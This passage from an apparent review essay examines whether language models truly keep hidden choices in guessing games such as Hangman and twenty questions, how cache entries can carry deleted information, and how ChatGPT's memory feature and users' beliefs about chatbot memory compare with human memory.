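For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 never answered "yes" in 2,000 trials. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were responding to how likely a guess was to be right. Any particular guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the more plausible reply.

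A sum near zero shows that the model either had no number or had one and answered "no" regardless. Concluding that it had no number therefore requires assuming that it answered honestly.

We can infer even less from a sum of 1. A program that always uses seven answers yes to seven and no to everything else, so its sum is exactly 1, although it stores nothing during the game. A program that ignores the question and answers yes a tenth of the time also averages a sum of 1. Both programs would pass the test suggested by Huang and colleagues, in which a tester could identify a machine by a sum far from 1.

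One version of GPT-4o, with a sum of 1.085, behaved rather like the first program. With almost no randomness in choosing tokens, it answered yes to seven in 89.5% of trials and to six in 8.5%, for a nearly perfect sum of 0.985. The sum also depended heavily on the range of numbers. It was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty, whereas a player who had really picked a number would score 1 in both cases.

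### Contradictions in a long game

The second test by Huang and colleagues is a longer version of twenty questions. The model privately chooses an object and answers up to 250 random comparison questions, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant or longer than a pencil. The game ends when no object on a list of 60 fits all the answers. A player who remembers their object needs to make only one comparison per question, but a player without an object has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

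In 200 games, GPT-4o lasted a mean of 74.55 questions before contradicting itself, and it completed 13.5% of games without a contradiction. GPT-4o mini lasted a mean of 41.43 questions and completed none. Huang and colleagues then either told GPT-4o the object at every step, so that it had nothing to remember, or gave it the correct rankings of the objects by weight, length and so on.

| Help given to GPT-4o | Mean questions before a contradiction | Games completed, out of 200 |
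|---|---|---|
| None | 74.55 | 27 |
| Rankings | 55.34 | 6 |
| The object | 68.33 | 42 |
| The object and the rankings | 87.81 | 55 |

They conclude that the main obstacle is keeping a consistent object in mind. GPT-4o did complete twice as many games when it was told the object and given the rankings, so the lack of a stored object probably contributed. But it still failed in 145 of those 200 games, and a missing hidden state can't explain those failures.

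In such a long game, even rare contradictions can produce a low score. If contradictions occurred at a steady rate, about one per 125 questions would explain the result without help, and about one per 190 would explain the result with both kinds of help. By this rough measure, the help removed only about a third of the contradictions.

The rankings may also have been less useful than they seem. Huang and colleagues argue that GPT-4o didn't fail because it lacked the facts, since the rankings alone made it do worse. But each object appears in only one of the five published rankings. A tiger is ranked by weight but not by volume, so a model would still have to work out whether a tiger is bigger than a washing machine.

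Their third test is a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats the sequence, and then moves and removes numbers as instructed without writing any of them down. Early on it sets one number aside. The steps guarantee that the last number left matches this one, whatever the original four were. Models that answered without written working named matching numbers in at most 26% of trials. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 96.7% and 100% of trials, respectively.

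The low scores could result from losing the numbers or from failing to carry out so many steps without writing anything down. High scores are ambiguous too, because a player who knows the trick can answer correctly by naming any number twice. Seven appeared in 68.5% of o4-mini's correct answers, so a tendency to pick one number may have raised scores here as well.

### Whether there was a choice to forget

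In these games, a model can appear to choose something and later forget it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, describe their results in roughly this way. They told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers or one of ten objects. After each answer, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation which one the model had chosen, so that the question couldn't affect the main game.

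On 43% of turns in the number game, GPT-4o named a different target than it had the time before, although another model found no contradictions in its answers. Most of the models tested changed targets at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' internal goals drift even when their answers stay consistent.

This assumes that a goal existed before anyone asked about it. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the question may have produced the choice. The question adds text, which changes the model's internal activity before the model answers. A different answer on a later turn may therefore mean only that the model now favours a different number.

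Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to this point, and therefore the same internal state. So if one run later reports option 3 and another reports option 7, the difference cannot come from a choice made before the models were asked. The models' later answers did spread probability across the ten options.

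The models could use a choice reliably once it was in their text. In a second version of the test, the prompt stated that the model's secret choice was option 8. The models then gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift between turns almost disappeared. In a third version, the model picked an option and the software added it to the conversation. Later answers followed that choice in about 99% of cases.

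The argument rules out only a secret that differs between runs with identical text. A model could still have a secret that is the same in every run, such as a strong preference for option 8 formed as soon as it reads the list. The spread of answers makes this unlikely for these two models and this prompt, but another model might have such a preference.

### A proof that chatbots can't play Hangman

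*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical proof that an ordinary chatbot can't keep a secret of this kind. In Hangman, the host chooses a word and shows a blank for each letter. The other player guesses letters, and the host fills in any that are in the word.

The proof concerns an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation. Its probabilities for the next reply are a fixed function of the text that both players can see. Baldelli and colleagues define two things that a good host should do. Its replies should all be correct for one fixed secret word, and the conversation should leave at least one other word possible until the rules of the game settle the answer. They claim that no agent of this type can guarantee both. Their argument, with example words added, is as follows:

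1. Suppose the conversation so far shows only five blanks, so the word could be "apple" or "angle".
2. The player guesses P. The correct reply is yes if the word is "apple" and no if it is "angle".
3. The agent's reply depends only on the public conversation, which is the same in both cases. It must therefore give the same reply, or the same random mixture of replies, in both.
4. So it can't be correct in both cases.

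But an agent that always chooses "apple" meets both requirements, which should be impossible according to the theorem. It uses only the public conversation and a fixed rule. It meets the first requirement because all its replies are correct for one word, and the second because five blanks don't tell the player whether the word is "apple" or "angle".

The fourth step of the proof is mistaken because it requires the agent's replies to be correct for every word that fits the conversation, whereas the definition only requires them to be correct for some fixed secret. For example, an agent that always chooses "apple" never has to play a game in which the word is "angle".

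The secret can vary between conversations without being stored. An agent could count the letters in the player's opening message and choose the word at that position in a list. A different opening message could lead to a different word, but the agent could recompute the same word on every turn of a conversation. A player who didn't know the rule couldn't tell that the agent was recomputing its choice rather than storing it.

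The proof does show that an agent can't remember a choice that varies independently of the public text. If two games have the same conversation so far, but the secret is "apple" in one and "angle" in the other, something outside the conversation has to record the difference. This narrower result is still useful because people can pick different words in two games that begin identically. Independence also matters for secrecy, since if the public text determined the word, anyone who knew the rule for choosing it could work out the answer.

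### The same game continued in several ways

Baldelli and colleagues also tested how well models keep a secret in practice. After four turns of Hangman, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that fitted the game so far, such as "apple" or "angle", naming one candidate per copy. A model passed only if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four. It also failed if it had given the word away earlier.

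In a medical version of the test, the model privately chose a disease and answered questions about its symptoms. This resembles an exercise for medical students. If the disease changes during the conversation, a student may practise on a set of symptoms that no single patient would have.

The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed. In the first condition, the software discarded the model's reasoning after each turn. In the second, it kept all the reasoning but hid it from the player. In the third, a separate step after each reply rewrote a short set of private notes, which the model received on the next turn.

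| Game and what the model received | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, all earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Hangman, private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Diagnosis, public conversation only | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Diagnosis, all earlier reasoning | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
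| Diagnosis, private notes | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

The large improvement in Hangman from keeping notes didn't depend on stopping after four turns. When GPT-OSS 120B played for two, six or eight turns, it still passed at least 96% of games with notes and at most 18% without them. The notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as much as the full reasoning. Responsibility for writing the notes also mattered, and Qwen3 32B passed only 12% of Hangman games when it had to decide for itself when to update them.

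Having the secret available wasn't always enough to pass. Qwen3 32B passed 18% of the diagnosis games with notes, and in that game it tended to reveal the disease too early. This is a failure to keep the secret, and a model that fails this way may still remember it.

The test can also overestimate memory. As in the "apple" counterexample to the theorem, a model that always chose the same word would give matching answers in every copy without storing anything. Real models do choose some answers more often than others. GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet", and Qwen3 235B tended to choose "apple". In the diagnosis game, both often chose sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease.

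Baldelli and colleagues also tested four existing memory systems that save and retrieve information from the public conversation. On Hangman, these did about as badly as having no memory system. But in the diagnosis game, GPT-OSS 120B passed 50% of the time with one of them, Mem0, the same rate as when it managed its own private notes by rewriting them in full. The Mem0 entries shown in the paper contain things like the player's guesses, but not the secret. The model might have scored this high because it has a favourite disease, though the paper doesn't test this.

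A better test would change the notes during a game. If someone replaced "planet" with "puzzle", a model that uses the notes should start giving answers that fit "puzzle". Another useful test would give different runs the same public conversation but different secrets, since a model that relied on the same favourite word every time couldn't answer correctly in all of them.

"Private" has two meanings in these studies. Baldelli and colleagues count a note as private if the player can't see it, even though the model receives it as text. Huang and colleagues want to know what a model can remember without receiving it as text, so by their standard even a perfect score with notes doesn't measure working memory.

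### What the cache can add

A transformer keeps a key-value cache between tokens, which the player can't see, and the secret might be stored there. When a model writes "I've thought of a number", its internal activity at those words might already favour a particular number, such as seven, and the model might draw on that activity when it answers later questions.

The cache could hold a choice, but that choice can't differ between two runs with the same model and text. The software computes the cache from the text, so the cache is the same in both runs apart from tiny rounding differences. Randomness enters when the software picks a token, which then becomes part of the text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) notes that some services reuse the cache when two requests have matching prompts. If two people start a guessing game with identical messages, the service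 could use the same cached numbers for both, and any "secret" in those numbers would be the same for both players.

Experiments can test whether a model's internal activity contains even a shared choice before it answers. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied models that had to answer from one of two conflicting documents. In a Qwen model, a probe could identify almost perfectly which document the model was following while the answer was forming, but the signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt. Choosing between documents differs from thinking of a number, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model chooses as soon as it receives the instruction.

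#### When the text is gone but the cache remains

If the software deletes part of the text after the model has processed it, the cache can still contain information that the remaining text lacks. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then removes the block and its cache entries but keeps the summary's entries. The model computed the summary's entries while it could still attend to the whole block, so they can carry details that the summary text leaves out.

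To test whether this mattered, Kontonis and colleagues recomputed the cache from the same summaries and the original prompt, without the deleted blocks. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model was trained with the richer entries and the recomputed ones were unfamiliar. The result still shows that the two caches weren't interchangeable, even though the visible text was identical.

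They then inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and trained a probe to read it from the cache entries for that block's summary, which didn't mention the passcode. The probe identified 60 to 70% of the digits, compared with 10% by chance. It identified 23 to 27% from the next summary, which the model wrote after the software had removed the block with the passcode. The probe did no better than chance on a summary written before the passcode appeared.

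So a transformer can carry forward information that nobody can reconstruct from the remaining text. This resembles a person taking an N-back test more closely than the usual setup does, because the model has processed the item but no longer has it in its input. The test wouldn't satisfy Huang and colleagues, because the passcode was once in the input. The probe also doesn't show that the model could use the passcode to answer a question.

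A Hangman host could in principle write its word in hidden reasoning, and the software could delete the word but keep later cache entries that still carried information about it. Two games with the same remaining text could then have different secret words. The narrower version of the Hangman theorem allows this, because the host's replies would no longer depend only on the public conversation.

### Whether current products keep their reasoning

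In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on Hangman. Gemini showed summaries of its reasoning, which made it unusually easy to see that its secret word changed between turns. In the first turn, it settled on "GALAXY" in its reasoning. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the new reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini said no.

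Products of that period often discarded reasoning between turns. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide that covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, says that the interface automatically ignores reasoning from previous turns. *Chat Completion API with reasoning Models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes guidance that one of the company's interfaces discards reasoning after every request. Another discussion, *Responses API Context Management*, quotes a guide saying that a newer interface doesn't pass reasoning from older turns to the model, even if a developer sends it.

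Newer Claude models can keep a chosen word from one turn to the next. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, if the application sends back Claude's reasoning from earlier turns, the usable parts stay in the context and Claude can build on them. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic also hides the text of the reasoning by default. A developer can therefore build a Hangman game in which the model receives its chosen word on every turn and the player never sees it, provided that the word is in the reasoning and the application returns that reasoning.

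The secret word can still get lost if the application changes models. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that on Anthropic's interface, a conversation keeps its earlier reasoning when it moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, but the interface drops Fable's reasoning when the conversation moves the other way. A game that began on Fable 5.2 could therefore lose its secret word halfway through, while the blanks and guesses in the public conversation stayed unchanged.

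## What people infer when a chatbot is said to remember

The names researchers give to the parts of a program can mislead them. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized such names as "wishful mnemonics" in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Paine (2009) explains in a blog post with the same title that a wishful mnemonic describes what a programmer would like the program to do, regardless of what it actually does.

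*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's objection to a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott says the researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead, then trying to convince someone that it implements part of understanding.

The term "memory cells" suggests that an LSTM retains words, but the LSTM that Armeni and colleagues tested kept only the gist of a list. "Induction head" is a more neutral name. The claim that these heads help a model repeat a list depends on experiments that disabled them, so it would be just as convincing if the heads had an arbitrary label such as G0034.

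Mitchell gives the same warning about the names of tests. When models outscored people on "reading comprehension" benchmarks, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of the skill. The name "working memory capacity" can mislead in the same way when the model being scored still has every letter in its prompt.

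Mitchell argues that such words, even if experts mean them only as shorthand, mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think. Her evidence is mostly quotations, such as a researcher's remark that the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win". These show that experts talk this way, but only an experiment could show that the words affect what experts believe.

### What ChatGPT's memory feature does

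Companies use the same vocabulary for their products. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets the chatbot use information from earlier conversations. Some of this information is kept in saved memories, which are short notes about things like the user's name or dietary preferences. The chatbot can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A newer version keeps a continually updated summary about the user instead of a list of notes. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says that the background process that picks out useful information from past chats is called "dreaming", a clear example of a wishful mnemonic.

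The software searches a user's history for relevant information only when this is likely to improve the response. As Lin notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), products put stored information back into the prompt selectively. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on, so some of this information could affect a later model's weights.

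A saved note can leave out things that a person would remember. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter describes once asking for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils. ChatGPT has since treated this as a lasting dislike. A friend would probably also remember the occasion, and could ask whether the reporter hates lentils or was cooking for someone who can't eat them. A chatbot with only the note "dislikes lentils" would lack the information needed to ask this.

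Many notes are also things the user never asked the chatbot to save. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries from 80 users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. One entry it quotes says that the user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. This reads more like an assessment of the user than a request to remember something. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, however, describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember.

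Deletion is where the feature differs most from human memory, because the same fact can be in several places. The table follows OpenAI's description.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | Any saved memory that came from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalize answers | Mentions in past chats, and possibly logs for up to 30 days |
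| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original source |
| Turns off the use of chat history | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Turns off memory altogether | Personalization from memory stops | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns the feature on again |

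To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up and any other source that contains it. A friend can promise not to mention something again, which is like the third row of the table, but can't delete the memory. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a person might therefore be pleasantly surprised that deletion is possible and wrongly assume that one deletion is enough.

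### What users believe about chatbot memory

Few studies have asked what people believe about chatbot memory, and most of those are small interview studies. *Understanding Users’ Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM’s RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews with 18 users about their mental models of chatbot memory, which it describes as not yet well understood. In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about the memory feature and privacy. In an earlier interview study, *Ghost of the past* (2024), the researchers explained how memory works at each stage before asking for opinions, so the results can't show what participants would have believed without the explanation.

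*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations for prompts in which people referred to earlier conversations as if the model had access to them. One person asked for a reminder of some instructions they had given earlier, and the chatbot replied that it kept nothing from one interaction to the next. Another insisted that they had already provided a script. The researchers left out people who pasted in the earlier conversation, since they evidently didn't expect the model to remember it without help.

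A prompt can't show whether its writer was sure that the model remembered or only hoped it did. The same request might also be reasonable today in a product that uses past chats, so whether the belief is a misconception depends on the product and its settings.

Some users want a kind of control over a chatbot's memory that nobody has over a friend's. Participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) noticed that their chatbot didn't consistently remember their conversations. One participant didn't want it to bring up negative feelings they had already vented about. Another suggested a way to block particular memories for a while and reactivate them later.

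None of these studies isolated the effect of the word "remember". Researchers could tell half the participants in an experiment that a chatbot "remembers" their preferences and the other half that its software saves notes about them, then compare what the two groups expect. The closest evidence comes from research on mental capacities in general.

### Experiments on attributed mental capacities

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues recruited 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026). They randomly assigned each participant to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, including the cognitive capacity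 "remembering things".

| Capacities | Mean after the companion video | Mean in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The overall difference remained when the researchers excluded five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. But the effect was only about half a point on the cognitive and emotional scales. The other groups already gave the cognitive capacities a mean rating of 4.47, so most of people's willingness to say that a model remembers or reasons didn't come from the video.

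In August 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same effect of the companion video in 604 new participants, who rated ten of the capacities, including remembering. These participants also answered eight difficult factual questions after reading responses from a fictitious language model called Theta. The videos made no significant difference to how much participants relied on Theta, as measured by how often they gave the same answer, which was between 74% and 77% in all four groups.

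Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults to rate from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The ratings formed two groups, intelligence (including memory, knowing and deciding) and experience (including happiness and hope). The mean rating was 59.4 for intelligence and 12.3 for experience.

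The participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. The advice came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time. When it disagreed with their first answer, people switched 58% of the time.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Among those who attributed little experience to it, each extra 10 points for intelligence was associated with roughly 3 percentage points more switching. People who rated it higher for experience switched less often. These are correlations, and the researchers combined the memory rating with nine others, so the study doesn't show that believing ChatGPT has a memory makes people follow its advice.

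### Mistaken inferences

#### From recall to feeling

The two experiments suggest that most people don't infer feelings from recall. If they did, a chatbot that they rated highly for memory should also get high ratings for emotion. Colombatto and colleagues found that memory and emotion ratings fell into different groups with very different averages. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the emotional ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale even after the companion video. Some people may still infer feelings from recall. When Colombatto and colleagues asked directly about consciousness, 57% of participants allowed some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, although the median rating was only 6 out of 100.

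How a chatbot talks about the past may affect what people infer about it more than whether it gets the facts right. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which autobiographical references and emotional tone led people to perceive more experience in a chatbot. A survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors* found that apparent knowledge mattered less than self-reflection and emotional expression, although the same cue could raise one person's attributions and lower another's. A chatbot could produce both "You told me that Paul has a guitar" and "I still remember how happy you were about Paul's guitar" from the same saved note, but the second sounds much more like a report of an experience.

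In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) connect this with the ELIZA effect (named after an early chatbot), the tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanisms justify. They think personalization that resembles memory strengthens the effect.

People can recall a fact without reliving anything. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France don't remember learning it. Recall alone is therefore poor evidence of experience in a chatbot, whether or not AI systems could be conscious.

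#### From a human-like score to human limits

Researchers are probably more prone to this error than users are. A reported working memory capacity of about three doesn't imply that GPT-3.5 will lose track of a recipe with ten ingredients, though someone who reads that figure might expect it to. Other models with human-like N-back scores could repeat 50 digits.

Users can make a similar mistake by expecting a chatbot to forget gradually, as people do. Someone who mentions an illness in January may assume it will have faded from the chatbot's memory by summer. A saved note doesn't fade, and it may affect an answer a year later if nobody has deleted or changed it.

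The idea that a chatbot never forgets is wrong. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory feature doesn't keep every detail of every conversation. According to Windows Report, the company measured the chatbot's factual recall at 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026.

#### From talk of remembering to reliability

A model can write "I remember" when neither the prompt nor any saved note contains the fact. It can also answer incorrectly when there is a stored record. The factual recall score on OpenAI's test was 82.8%, so about one answer in six was wrong.

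Asking the chatbot what it remembers is an incomplete check, because the summary ChatGPT shows can omit details that the system might still use. The list of sources that may appear under an answer can also be incomplete.

Users may not notice a false memory if it fits the rest of the answer. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, people agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent, but 62% when the response contradicted itself. They also agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, probably because the questions were outside their knowledge. People can usually correct a chatbot that gets their diet wrong, but they may not remember exactly what they said about a contract six months ago.

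This error probably has the most serious practical consequences of the three. People already rate ChatGPT fairly highly on the group of capacities that includes memory, and those ratings are correlated with accepting its advice. They could therefore rely too much on what a chatbot claims to remember, even if they don't believe it feels anything.

### Whether to keep the word

In everyday use, it is helpful to say "ChatGPT remembers that I don't like lentils." The speaker can correctly predict that the next meal plan will probably leave them out, without needing to know anything about prompts or databases. Freire and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals, an approach he called the intentional stance.

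The word "memory" also helps researchers think of experiments. Janik tested interference and spaced repetition in GPT-J because psychologists had studied them in people, and a meaningless name such as G0034 would not have suggested either experiment. *Learning to Remember* uses terms from human memory to make design questions more precise, such as whether a stored item is an event, a fact or a temporary state, and whether the system should later revise or forget it. It attributes many failures to putting different types of memory in a single store. It also warns that the shared terms are not evidence that a language model's memory is equivalent to a person's.

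Avoiding the word "remember" can also mislead people. Lin describes two opposite misconceptions: that a chatbot learns from every conversation, and that it remembers nothing. Someone who believes it remembers nothing might tell it things they wouldn't want stored. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers, too, can be too quick to deny that a model has a capacity.

The best reason to qualify the word "memory" is that it is ambiguous. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide for engineers, observes that the things engineers call memory fail in different ways, so an engineer learns very little from a report that "the memory failed."

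Lin recommends describing capabilities in functional terms. Users should ask where the product stores information and how it reuses it, rather than whether a model remembers them. Freire and colleagues want descriptions that are specific to a capacity. They also suspect that grammar contributes to people seeing chatbots as human, because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as an intentional speaker, but they don't claim to have shown this effect.

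Following this advice, a chatbot could replace "I remember that you dislike lentils" with "There is a saved note that you dislike lentils, based on a meal plan you once asked for." The longer sentence shows the user what to delete and makes it easier to see that the note may be a wrong guess.

In research writing, "GPT-J remembers that Paul has a guitar" could be rewritten as "When the prompt includes the fact that Paul has a guitar, GPT-J gives 'guitar' the highest probability of any noun after 'Paul has a'." The new sentence makes clear that the claim is purely functional.

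There is little evidence about how much such rewording helps. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the video that presented language models as machines didn't reduce the capacities people attributed to them, compared with no video. In the second experiment, people who had watched the video agreed with Theta's self-contradictory responses 57% of the time, a little below the overall 62%. Explaining how models work may therefore make people more careful without changing what they think a model can do. But the video lasted several minutes, and a single reworded sentence may have less effect.

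Qualifying "remember" every time would be tedious. The qualification is most useful when someone has to act on the claim, for example to delete personal information, check a medical detail or compare a model's score with a person's. A product could keep "remembers" on the button and show next to it where the saved note is stored and which conversation it came from.
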